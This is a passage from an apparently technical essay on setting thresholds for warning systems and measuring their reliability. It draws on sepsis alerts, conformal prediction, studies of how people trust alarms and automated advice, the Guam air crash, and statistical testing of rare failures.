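The new version is clearly better. In the four-system study, Wong and colleagues compared both versions at a hit rate of 60%, and the positive predictive value rose from 7–14% to 13–26%. Hospitals can use such an improvement to catch more patients or to raise fewer false alarms. At the threshold in the table, Mass General Brigham would catch far more septic patients than Michigan did in 2021, while evaluating about as many patients for each true case.

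Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which most alerts would be true, even at scores that few patients reached. Under two other official definitions of sepsis, the positive predictive value was 7% and 6% instead of 11%. The model brought a net benefit only at low threshold probabilities, that is, for a hospital that considers a false alarm much less harmful than a miss. With nearly 8 false alarms per true one, a miss has to be at least 8 times as harmful as a false alarm for the alerts to be worthwhile. That ratio seems easy to defend if an alert leads to a nurse's check, and harder if it leads straight to antibiotics.

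The burden grows when staff see every alert. Wong and colleagues also counted each score separately and checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. By that measure, staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each true one. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate. At Tufts, muting lowered the area under the curve for individual scores from 0.62 to 0.53, which is barely better than chance. The researchers think this probably happened because an early false alarm silenced the later alert that would have come just before the sepsis.

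### Choosing when the loss cannot be undone

For sepsis, a hospital can at least estimate the costs of each error and average them over thousands of patients. The expected-loss rule is much more controversial when one error is irreversible or people cannot agree on its cost. If one expert thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and another thinks it is 100,000 times as bad, the rule sets their alarm thresholds at probabilities of about 1% and 0.001%. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) adds that the rule does not guarantee that either error rate stays below a chosen level.

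Average costs can also hide the worst outcomes. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) compares the usual threshold with one that minimises the average loss in the worst scenarios only. The second threshold has the same form of formula but uses the costs from those scenarios. In an invented example, if a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm on average but 5,000 times as much in the worst scenarios, the threshold drops from 2% to 0.02%.

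A designer who sets a fixed cap on misses doesn't need to give them a numerical weight. The Neyman–Pearson approach limits the more serious error, then makes the other as small as possible. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) describes methods that, with high probability, keep the true error rate under the cap, not just the rate in the test sample. The approach fits well when a requirement derived from a hazard already limits misses.

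Capping one error rate can make the other very large. On the sepsis curve above, a 5% cap on misses would produce false alarms in 55% of safe cases. The cap may also be arbitrary. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that statisticians usually set it at 0.05 by convention. A cap chosen without regard to the base rate permits the same share of misses whether the danger arises daily or once a century.

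*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) describes a method that caps both error rates and lets the classifier give no decision on uncertain cases. On data about criminal reoffending, the standard method, which had to classify everyone, met a 25% limit on one error but was well above 25% on the other. With indecisions allowed, both errors were typically below the limit. This is a good solution where a person or a slower test can take the undecided cases, but in an emergency with two minutes to respond, an indecision has the same effect as no warning.

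Worst-case rules dispense with probabilities as well. The designer picks the action whose worst result is less bad. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, this rule makes the component sound regardless of the evidence, so it is useless as a warning. A milder version treats only the base rate as unknown and sets the threshold where C_miss times the miss rate equals C_false times the false-alarm rate. The average loss is then the same at any base rate, but the designer again needs the costs.

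Another variant minimises regret, the loss compared with the best choice in hindsight. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) uses this variant to make the precautionary principle precise. The safe option is preferred if the risky option's greatest regret in unforeseen situations, multiplied by a weight for those situations, exceeds the safe option's weighted regret in foreseen ones. Someone must still choose the weight for unforeseen situations and judge how bad they could be.

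Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reject cost-benefit analysis for what they call ruin, meaning total and irreversible failure. They argue that small risks accumulate over many repetitions and that no benefit can outweigh a possible infinite cost. They reserve the argument for widespread harm and exclude nuclear energy, whose harm they consider comparatively limited.

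A defender of expected loss can reply that the lost future belongs in C_miss, as a very large but finite number. I doubt anyone could defend a particular number, but an infinite cost doesn't help either. If only a miss has infinite cost, the threshold is zero and the alarm always sounds. If a false alarm does too, the threshold is undefined.

The point about repetition does not depend on infinite costs, because a designer can limit the probability of ruin over the system's lifetime. Suppose that limit is 1% over 50 years, divided equally between misses and false alarms. Suppose also that either error would be ruinous because nobody is there to catch it. If real danger arises once a year, the miss rate must stay below 1 in 10,000. If the component makes a judgement every hour, it makes 438,000 over the 50 years, so the false-alarm rate must stay below about 1 in 88 million. The designer can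 then use the trade-off curve to check whether any threshold meets both limits.

The choice of 50 years is arbitrary, and a limit on ruin ignores every smaller harm. The limit works best when the designer applies it first and then uses expected loss to choose among the thresholds that pass. If none passes, the designer has to add another barrier or do without the component.

### Capping the miss rate with conformal prediction

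A cap on misses has to hold for future events, and dangerous events are often scarce. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting a threshold from a small number of them. Luo and colleagues apply it to a system that warns drivers when another car is about to come too close:

1. Collect past situations that turned out to be unsafe.
2. For each, record the score that the system gave beforehand, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car.
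3. When a new situation arises, compare its score with the recorded ones.
4. Sound the alarm unless the new situation looks safer than nearly all the past unsafe ones.

Suppose an alarm sounds unless a new situation looks safer than all 19 past unsafe cases. If the new situation is unsafe and comes from the same source as those cases, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when they are all ranked by how safe they look. The system misses it only if it ranks as the safest, which has a probability of 1 in 20, or 5%. In general, the lowest cap on the probability of a miss that M past unsafe cases can support is 1 / (M + 1).

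The limit on misses holds regardless of the model's accuracy. On one set of driving data, Luo and colleagues used 50 to 70 unsafe examples, and misses stayed within the calculated limit while the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. For a robot that predicts whether its grip on an object will fail, they set a 5% limit on misses, and the miss rate was 5% and the false-alarm rate 11%. When they replaced the robot's score with random numbers, misses still stayed within the limit, but the alarm sounded in 90% to 95% of safe cases.

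Having too few unsafe examples has a similar effect. Luo and colleagues prove that a rule based only on such rankings must have a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (M + 1) × ε, where M is the number of unsafe examples and ε is the cap on misses. With nine unsafe examples and a 5% cap, at least half of all safe cases trigger the alarm. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes a clinical system that needed nine examples of the dangerous event to set a 10% cap, but the planned sample contained only about seven on average.

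When real failures are too rare or too costly, developers can simulate them. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) built an alert that tells a test pilot to abandon a manoeuvre a quarter of a second before sideways acceleration becomes excessive. They set the threshold using 50 simulated unsafe runs. Over ten repetitions, each tested on 500 runs, the miss rate stayed below the chosen cap. The cap holds for the real aircraft only if the simulated failures resemble real ones.

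In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) use a related method to silence false heart alarms in intensive care. Their system keeps each alarm, suppresses it or defers it for review. They limit the share of suppressed alarms that were genuine to 5%, with 95% confidence. On the standard test set, the system suppressed 74.8% of false alarms and 1.5% of genuine ones. A stricter 2% limit was almost never achievable with the available data.

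Their limit applies to the share of suppressed alarms that are genuine, so the miss rate can exceed it. In a larger cross-check, loosening the limit from 5% to 10% increased the number of genuine alarms silenced from 105 to 690 out of 4,323, or 16%.

### Why the conformal guarantee is an average

The 5% in the conformal guarantee is an average over the sets of past cases the developer might have collected. With 19 unsafe cases and the threshold set at the safest-looking one, the true miss rate exceeds 10% in about 14% (0.9^19) of such sets, and the developer can't tell whether theirs is one of them. The developer needs 59 unsafe cases to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, by the same formula that gave 299 normal cases for a 1% false-alarm rate.

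It is also an average over situations, so it can hide a much higher miss rate in bad conditions, as with the No Entry signs. Misses may also cluster. Luo and colleagues consider this a minor concern for a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but a company with a large fleet could have many failures at once. They found little sign of clustering in their driving data.

The ranking argument fails if new dangerous events differ from the old ones. A new type of danger, sensor or season can greatly weaken the guarantee, but a change in the base rate alone does not, because the method uses only unsafe cases. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the first months of COVID-19. The share of cases in which the guarantee held fell by less than 1% in some tasks and by more than 70% in others.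 Standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks but gave almost no indication of which would fail badly.

Developers can try to correct for a shift by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), which studies classifiers that screen for harmful content, cautions that this correction restores the guarantee only if the weights are accurate. Developers have to estimate those weights from the new data, which are scarcest just after the shift.

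### Checking very small and very large probabilities

Conformal methods need only a score that ranks cases, whereas the expected-loss rule needs accurate probabilities, often ones close to 0 or 1. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the right decision depends on whether a stated probability of 0.001 is accurate or should be 0.0001 or 0.01.

To check, an assessor collects many cases with about the same stated probability and counts how often the danger was present. *Safe Start* (2026) shows why this becomes so hard: the error relative to p grows as p shrinks. The typical relative error in n independent cases is

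√((1 − p) / (n × p))

Estimating a probability of 0.1 with a relative error of 10% takes 900 cases, and estimating a probability of 0.001 with the same relative error takes about 100,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calculates that a probability of one in a billion would take about 100 billion.

Ordinary calibration scores are too coarse to check risk estimates near a very low alarm threshold. Dutta and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.05 for the sepsis model, which is roughly the average gap between predicted and observed risk. That is 50 times a threshold of 0.001. A model could output 0.001 whenever the true risk was 0.01, and its calibration error would barely increase.

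Probabilities near 1 are also hard to check if the danger is rare. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a test with 100,000 cases contains about ten dangerous ones. Even if the component gave a probability of 0.999 to exactly those ten, this would be weak evidence that the 0.999 is accurate, because if the true probability were only 0.9, all ten cases would still turn out to be dangerous 35% of the time.

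Miss rates are easier to measure than calibration because testers can deliberately collect or stage dangerous cases, while calibration depends on how often dangerous cases occur naturally. A designer without enough data to check the extreme probabilities should therefore use them only to rank cases and set the threshold from measured miss and false-alarm rates.

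## Measuring how people respond to alarms and advice

The expected-loss rule assumes that people respond correctly to alarms and that the absence of an alarm doesn't change what they do. In decision support, the outcome depends on how a person actually behaves. A nurse may ignore a true alarm, a pilot may obey a false one, and either may stop watching for danger because they rely on the component to detect it. A designer therefore has to measure how people behave with the component, including when it is wrong.

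### The person and the component as one unit

Whether a dangerous event gets a response depends on the component's hit rate h, the share a of its true alarms on which people act, and the share s of the events it misses that people notice on their own:

share of dangerous events acted on = h × a + (1 − h) × s

Suppose clinicians on a ward recognise 65% of septic patients in time without any aid. The hospital then installs a model with a hit rate of 60%, and clinicians act on 90% of its true alarms (the figures for the clinicians are invented). If they still recognise 65% of the patients the model misses, the ward catches 80% in time. If they start to assume that patients without an alarm don't have sepsis, and recognise only 20% of those the model misses, the ward catches 62%, slightly fewer than without the model. Testing the model alone would not reveal this difference, because the model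 is the same in both cases.

A similar sum gives the share of safe cases in which people act needlessly. It adds the false alarms they obey to the times they act without an alarm.

### Compliance and reliance

Researchers use "compliance" to mean acting on an alarm and "reliance" to mean relaxing while the component is silent. A perfectly rational user's compliance would depend only on how often alarms are true, and their reliance only on how often silence correctly indicates that nothing is wrong. False alarms would then make the user slower to respond to alarms, while misses would make them spend more time checking for themselves.

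Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this prediction in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; published as a journal article in 2007). At the University of Illinois, 32 students used a joystick to track a drifting target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials. One group worked unaided, and a second had a voice alert that was always right. For the other two groups, the alert was wrong in 32 of the 80 trials, giving only false alarms in one group and only misses in the other. The students knew which type of error to expect.

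Of the two faulty aids, one was correct 56% of the time when it gave an alarm, and the other was correct 56% of the time when it stayed silent. The agreement rates for each type of trial are as follows.

| Aid | Failures the students caught | Needless responses to a normal gauge | Seconds to respond to a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 96% | 7% | 0.41 |
| 32 false alarms | 93% | 30% | 1.69 |
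| 32 misses | 96% | 18% | 0.37 |

Misses did not reduce compliance, and students with the miss-prone aid responded to its few alarms immediately because those alarms were always true. False alarms made students take four times as long to respond as with the perfect aid, and longer than the unaided group, who took 0.91 seconds.

False alarms also reduced reliance, which the rational account does not predict. The false-alarm aid never missed a failure, so the students could safely ignore the gauge while the aid was silent, but they kept checking it. In the seconds before any alert, their tracking error averaged 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for the unaided and perfect-aid groups. The miss-prone group averaged 182, and the difference between the two faulty aids was not statistically significant. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms can damage trust in the whole aid because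 people notice them at once, whereas they may never notice a miss.

Students did worse with either faulty aid than with no aid. Without an aid, their detection score was equivalent to about 94% correct, assuming they made both types of error equally often. Student and aid together were right in 82% of trials when the aid gave false alarms and 89% when it had misses. Students with the perfect aid were right only about 95% of the time, although they would have scored 100% by always obeying it.

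These aids were extreme, since the false-alarm version went off on four out of five normal readings. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested milder errors and got results more favourable to false alarms. Student pilots did a tracking task while a cockpit display warned of other aircraft on a conflicting course. In 80 encounters, the simple on-off alert produced 10 false alarms and 10 misses in one experiment, and 16 false alarms and 4 misses in the next. With the second mix, in which about 72% of the alarms were still true, pilots complied with the alert less but tracked better and judged conflicts more accurately. A designer can probably trade some extra false alarms for fewer misses, but the benefit disappears if false alarms become too common, and finding that point requires testing with users.

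### Aids that are worse than no aid

Several researchers have looked for a general reliability threshold below which an aid does more harm than good. Wickens and Dixon (2007) compared published experiments and put the threshold at about 70% correct. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, analyzed 12 studies more formally for the FAA. They estimated 65%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. They found no reliable relationship between an aid's benefit and its hit rate, false-alarm rate or positive predictive value.

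The crossover is a poor requirement for rare dangers because it is stated in percent correct, and a system that never gives an alarm is correct almost all the time when the danger is rare. Rein and colleagues found this problem in an air traffic tool that predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. The tool was well above the crossover when they counted all the harmless pairs of aircraft it had correctly ignored, but well below it when they left those pairs out. The Epic sepsis model would also be above the crossover, although most of its alarms are false.

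The experiments also tested people under favorable conditions. Participants in the earlier comparison could see all the raw data behind the alert, and they knew or had learned that it made mistakes. Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on an aid below the crossover even when they would do better to ignore it.

### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond to alarms late, or not at all, after too many false ones. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured it in 138 students who performed a demanding task while alarms sounded. The share of true alarms was 25%, 50% or 75%. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to that share, so they responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest responded to nearly all alarms or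 nearly none.

Matching leads to high losses when a miss is the worse error. Suppose a quarter of alarms are true, people cannot tell which, and the loss is 1 for answering a false alarm and 10 for missing a true one. The expected loss per alarm is then 0.75 if people answer every alarm and 2.5 if they ignore every alarm. If they match, answering only a quarter of the alarms, it is about 2.1. This is nearly as high as ignoring them all, because three-quarters of the true alarms go unanswered.

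*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar records to study how working controllers responded to 495 real alerts that two aircraft might come too close. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that responses were slower. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, adds that a higher rate of false alerts was not associated with more cases of aircraft actually getting too close.

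The likely explanation is that controllers could see the danger for themselves. They were already watching the aircraft on radar and had often turned one of them before the alert sounded. In the Illinois experiment, by contrast, participants had to read a difficult gauge to check an alarm, while the target drifted away. The controllers' exceptions fit this explanation. When a conflict was hard to picture, they relied more on the alert system and complied less with its alerts. A cry-wolf effect is therefore most likely when people cannot easily check an alarm, which is also when they most need one.

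The controllers' result may not carry over to systems with far more false alarms, such as the Epic model. Some air traffic control alerts also have high false-alarm rates. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated how many alerts were unnecessary from the length of the alerts and the timing of controllers' responses. For warnings that an aircraft was too low, the estimate was 91% for aircraft in cruise and 61% around airports.

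### The warning that was switched off at Guam

An organisation can also react to false alarms by disabling the warning, and counting individual responses will not detect this. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit high ground while approaching Guam. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, 228 of the 254 people on board died.

Guam's radar system included a minimum safe altitude warning, which alerts air traffic controllers when an aircraft is too low so that they can tell the crew. The ground-proximity warning inside a cockpit is a separate device. Investigators found that the radar system's warning could not produce alerts across nearly all of Guam's airspace. An exhibit from the investigation, *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), traces this to settings that staff prepared in March 1993. The settings confined the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles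 out, less than 4% of the area inside the outer circle. The change was meant to eliminate numerous nuisance alerts.

The NTSB, the US accident investigator, concluded that the probable cause was that the captain briefed and flew the approach poorly and the other crew members failed to monitor it. It listed the captain's fatigue, the airline's inadequate training and the FAA's disabling of the warning as contributing factors. In the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), the investigators also criticise the FAA's quality assurance and judge that controllers would have had time to pass on an alert and the crew would have had time to avoid the crash. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA ordered an inspection of 191 such warning functions in the United States after the accident, and that technicians found software errors at two more sites.

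The new settings solved the nuisance alert problem but raised the miss rate near the runway to 100%. Counting only nuisance alerts before and after would have made the change look like a success. A hospital that mutes repeat alerts, or a crew that pulls a circuit breaker, makes the same kind of change on a smaller scale. Monitoring has to include every muted alarm and altered threshold, and the dangerous events that would have set off the original alarm.

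### Automation bias

Too much trust, by contrast, causes automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because no alert came, and errors of commission when they act on a wrong alert or recommendation. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews the evidence from aviation, medicine and defence.

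In one research programme, pilots said beforehand that they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but they did so in the simulator. Questionnaires about trust are therefore a weak substitute for watching what people do.

Medicine has more controlled experiments. In a large randomised study across 13 US states, clinicians diagnosed written cases with and without an AI model's advice. Accurate advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and advice from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. On these figures, advice starts to lower average accuracy once more than about 20% to 28% of it is wrong, which is near the crossover in the laboratory experiments.

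When biased advice came with explanations of the model's reasoning, it still lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 points, and the difference from biased advice without explanations was not statistically significant. In other studies in Stein's review, clinicians in 6% to 11% of consultations replaced their own correct answer with a wrong one after seeing the advice. When researchers deliberately gave junior doctors inaccurate computer readings of heart tracings, the doctors' accuracy fell from 57% to 48%.

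Newer AI models can bring larger gains. In a recent randomised trial of chest-pain triage that Stein describes, advice from GPT-4, a large language model from 2023, raised doctors' accuracy from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another. Current models are much stronger. Better advice leaves people with fewer errors to catch, but also with less practice at catching them and less reason to check. Stein argues that the worst failures of an aid that is right 95% of the time may come after its users have learned that checking is usually pointless.

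Skills can also fade. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, s in the formula falls over time, and a trial lasting one afternoon would overestimate it.

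Adding people doesn't reliably help. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. People who felt personally accountable for the result made fewer errors of both kinds, but merely following a procedure did not have the same effect. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot missile crews fired on a British and an American aircraft that their system had wrongly classified as threats, killing three people. A later analysis attributed the shootings to unwarranted trust in the classifications, which training had done too little to counter.

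### A false report about a Chinese ship

People can check advice only if they know where it came from. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a case in which this information seems to have been lost. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

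According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which retells CNN's account, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about information from a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the operation.

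The account rests on four unnamed sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Three senators have asked inspectors general to investigate, but according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened.

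If the account is right, the second AI step caused much of the harm. The first step produced a wrong answer, which an analyst might have doubted. The second put that answer into a report format that commanders normally treat as reliable, without indicating that the central claim came from a chatbot or how likely it was to be wrong. The commanders were not necessarily showing automation bias, because they may not have known they were reading a machine's output. Training them to question AI would not have helped unless the report had shown where its central claim came from.

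Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that, according to intelligence experts, the US government has no single standard for verifying information from AI tools. A simple rule would require every machine-generated claim to carry a label, kept through each rewriting, that names the tool, the original sources and the person who checked it. The case does not show how often such errors occur, since it became public only because somebody caught this one and others talked about it.

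### A sepsis alert that depended on the response

Few studies have linked clinicians' responses to an alert with patients' survival. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022) did so for the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning sepsis alert. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before they had received antibiotics.

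After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (about 19% in relative terms) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. A companion paper by Henry and colleagues (2022), *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, found that clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed 38% of those. Patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly had their first antibiotic order almost two hours sooner.

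Every patient in the study had an alert, so the analysis compared patients whose alert was promptly confirmed with all the others, not patients with and without alerts. Clinicians may confirm an alert quickly because the case is clear-cut or the ward is quiet, and either could improve survival regardless of the software. They may also hurry to the sickest patients, which would make the alert look less useful than it is. Statistical adjustment removes such differences only if they were recorded. The results are consistent with alerts helping when people act on them, but they don't show how many lives the alerts saved.

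*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2024) reports a trial that introduced a sepsis alert in 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals in random order. The risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15% lower with the alert. Because the alert used a simple written rule, the trial is evidence for prompting clinicians to look for sepsis, but not for any particular learned model.

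### What to measure in a trial

A trial should compare people working alone with people using the component, on the same kinds of cases and with their normal workload. The two overall results show whether the component helps. To find out why, the testers need several other measurements:

- **Responses to true and false alarms, counted separately.** A single response rate hides the difference between controllers who skip false alerts and students who skip alarms at random. Ignoring an alarm can be the right decision, as it was for the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov in 1983.
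- **Time to respond.** The students with frequent false alarms still caught 93% of failures, but took four times as long. A late response counts as a miss, just as a late alert does.
- **Dangerous events that the component misses.** These reveal s, and testers should compare it with the share of the same events that people notice when they work alone.
- **Changed answers.** Testers record a judgement before and after the advice, then count the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right.
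- **Performance on other work.** An alarm that improves one task can damage another by drawing attention away from it.

Misses by a good component are too rare to wait for, so testers have to plant them. The sample sizes are the same as for measuring the component's own miss rate. If people noticed all 59 of 59 planted misses, that would support a claim that they notice at least 95% of misses. But planting many errors in a short session teaches people to check, which makes the result too optimistic. The Illinois students met an error in two trials out of five, while users of a mature system may go months without one. A better test plants occasional misses during ordinary work and repeats the measurement after people have grown used to the component.

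### Which remedies have evidence

Reasonable evidence supports reducing unnecessary alarms. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, 15 care providers worked with default alarm limits and another 15 with limits fitted to the patient's condition. The second group had fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them. Any such change also needs a check for whether the system misses more real hazards, as the Guam case showed.

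The evidence on graded alarms, which have an intermediate level such as "possible conflict", is mixed. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit of three levels over two. In their first experiment, the extra level sped up pilots' responses when the tracking task was easy and slowed them when it was hard. Some earlier experiments they cite found that graded alerts improved detection.

Designers also cannot assume that people will correctly weigh a component's estimated certainty, though it may still be worth showing. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people received a yes-or-no judgement from a fairly accurate aid along with its estimated certainty. They made poor use of both, and person-aid pairs combined their information much less efficiently than pairs of people did.

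Training works better when people experience automation failures than when an instructor only warns them that failures are possible. Stein reports that such training reduces automation bias in aviation but does not eliminate it.

Another option is to have people record their own judgement before they see the advice. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. The procedure therefore protects against bad advice but also leads people to reject some good advice, so it is worthwhile only if following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting correct advice. It also takes time, so it is usually practical for a radiologist but not for a pilot taxiing towards a No Entry sign.

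## Estimating reliability from tests and operation

Designers need to know how often a component makes errors, even if people catch some of them. The most direct way to measure this is to give the component realistic demands and count its failures. This is practical when the required failure probability is 1 in 10,000, but almost never when it is 1 in a billion. In that case, assessors add other evidence, and the result depends on how strong that evidence is.

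### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose the component fails with probability p on each demand and the demands are independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p were exactly 1 in 10,000, the component would pass 29,956 tests in a row only 5% of the time. Testers who see that many successes and no failure can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that p is below 1 in 10,000. This is the rule that gave 299 normal cases for a false-alarm rate of 1%, written here for any confidence level:

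number of tests ≥ ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p)

The tables in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) show that the number of failure-free demands needed to support a claimed probability of failure is about 3 divided by that probability for 95% confidence, or 4.6 divided by it for 99%.

If one test fails, the claim needs more tests. The chance of seeing at most one failure must then be no more than 5% when p is at the limit:

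(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05

For a claim of 1 in 10,000, the numbers are roughly as follows.

| Failures seen | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 66,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 84,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 | 100,000 |

Testers must decide before they start how many failures to allow. If they plan 30,000 tests with no failures allowed, see one failure and extend the run to 47,000, they give a component whose failure rate is exactly at the limit two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

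The test also rejects many components that meet the limit. A component with half the allowed failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tests without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a component must have a failure rate about 28 times lower than the limit.

A 95% confidence level describes the test, not the probability that the component meets the limit. That probability also depends on how good the component was expected to be before the test, just as the share of alarms that are true depends on the base rate.

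### What the formula assumes

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the demands in testing and in later use must have exactly the same distribution. Their example is software with a maintenance mode that one input switches on. The manufacturer's operating records don't contain that input. If a customer's equipment occasionally sends it, the software will fail in service, even though the recorded and actual conditions differ in only that input. In another case, developers had assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

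The failure probability must also stay constant, the outcome of one demand must not affect the next, and testers must notice every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood allow a component with memory to meet these conditions by counting a whole sequence of inputs as one demand, if the software returns to its starting state afterwards. For Pai's taxiing alert, one demand would be one encounter with a No Entry sign, so a claim about missed signs needs 30,000 encounters rather than 30,000 images.

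No outdoor camera strictly meets the condition of identical distributions, so in practice the result is an approximation. The assessor has to work out how far off it could be.

### Why one in a billion is out of reach

Butler and Finelli showed in 1993 that testing becomes impractical when the required failure probability is very low. In their example, a system has a failure probability of 10^-9 for a 10-hour mission, so a single copy would run for an average of 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

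Even 114 years is optimistic, because one observed failure gives a very uncertain estimate. For 95% confidence, the 10,000 copies would have to run for about 340 years without a failure. Computing is far cheaper now than in 1993, and a million simulated copies would cut the 114 years to a little over one, but they would need 10 billion hours of realistic and varied input.

Finding and fixing faults does not avoid the problem. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how a program has improved as developers removed faults. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six experimental programs. The model predicted that the last fault developers had to remove would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Littlewood (2000) adds in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the latest fix may have introduced a new fault, which no trend in the earlier data can reveal.

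Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. A system with one input a day receives an average of 0.42 inputs in 10 hours. A failure probability of 10^-9 for that period allows a failure probability of about 2.4 × 10^-9 per input, or one failure in 417 million inputs. If each test takes 0.1 seconds, the first failure should appear after about 1.3 years of testing, and ten computers could run the same number of tests in under two months.

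They warn that this calculation is also optimistic. Slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and testers must also check whether every answer is correct. If an expert needed one minute per answer, checking 417 million answers would take nearly 800 years of continuous work.

### Which warning components qualify

A warning component fits the exception if demands are rare, each test is short, testers can produce realistic demands, and they know the right answers without consulting an expert each time.

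Demands on a reactor protection system are rare, and Littlewood names the nuclear industry as one that has long been able to simulate operation accurately. The tests that supported the licensing of the Sizewell B protection software were intensive, but they were not a statistically representative sample of real demands, so they could not be used directly to estimate the probability of failure. Testers later ran a statistical test. Littlewood cites it as an example of the 46,000 failure-free demands needed for 99% confidence that the software fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands.

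A hospital can test a sepsis model on thousands of old records in minutes. The weak point of such a test is the reference diagnoses, which depend on the chosen definition of sepsis. If experts disagree about 1 case in 100, no test can confirm a failure probability of 1 in 10,000.

Misses and false alarms need different test data. The lifetime limits in the earlier threshold example were 1 miss in 10,000 dangerous events and 1 false alarm in 88 million hourly judgements. Demonstrating both limits with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 dangerous events and 260 million safe hours without an error. Many sensors working in parallel could eventually record the safe hours. At one a year, 30,000 dangerous events would take 30,000 years to occur, so testers would have to stage or simulate them.

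### Using evidence from before the tests

A failure-free record on its own supports only modest predictions. Littlewood restates a result from a 1993 paper with Lorenzo Strigini: a system that has run for some time without failure has only an even chance of running as long again before it fails. For separate demands, the corresponding formula is:

probability of m further successes after k successes = (k + 1) / (k + m + 1)

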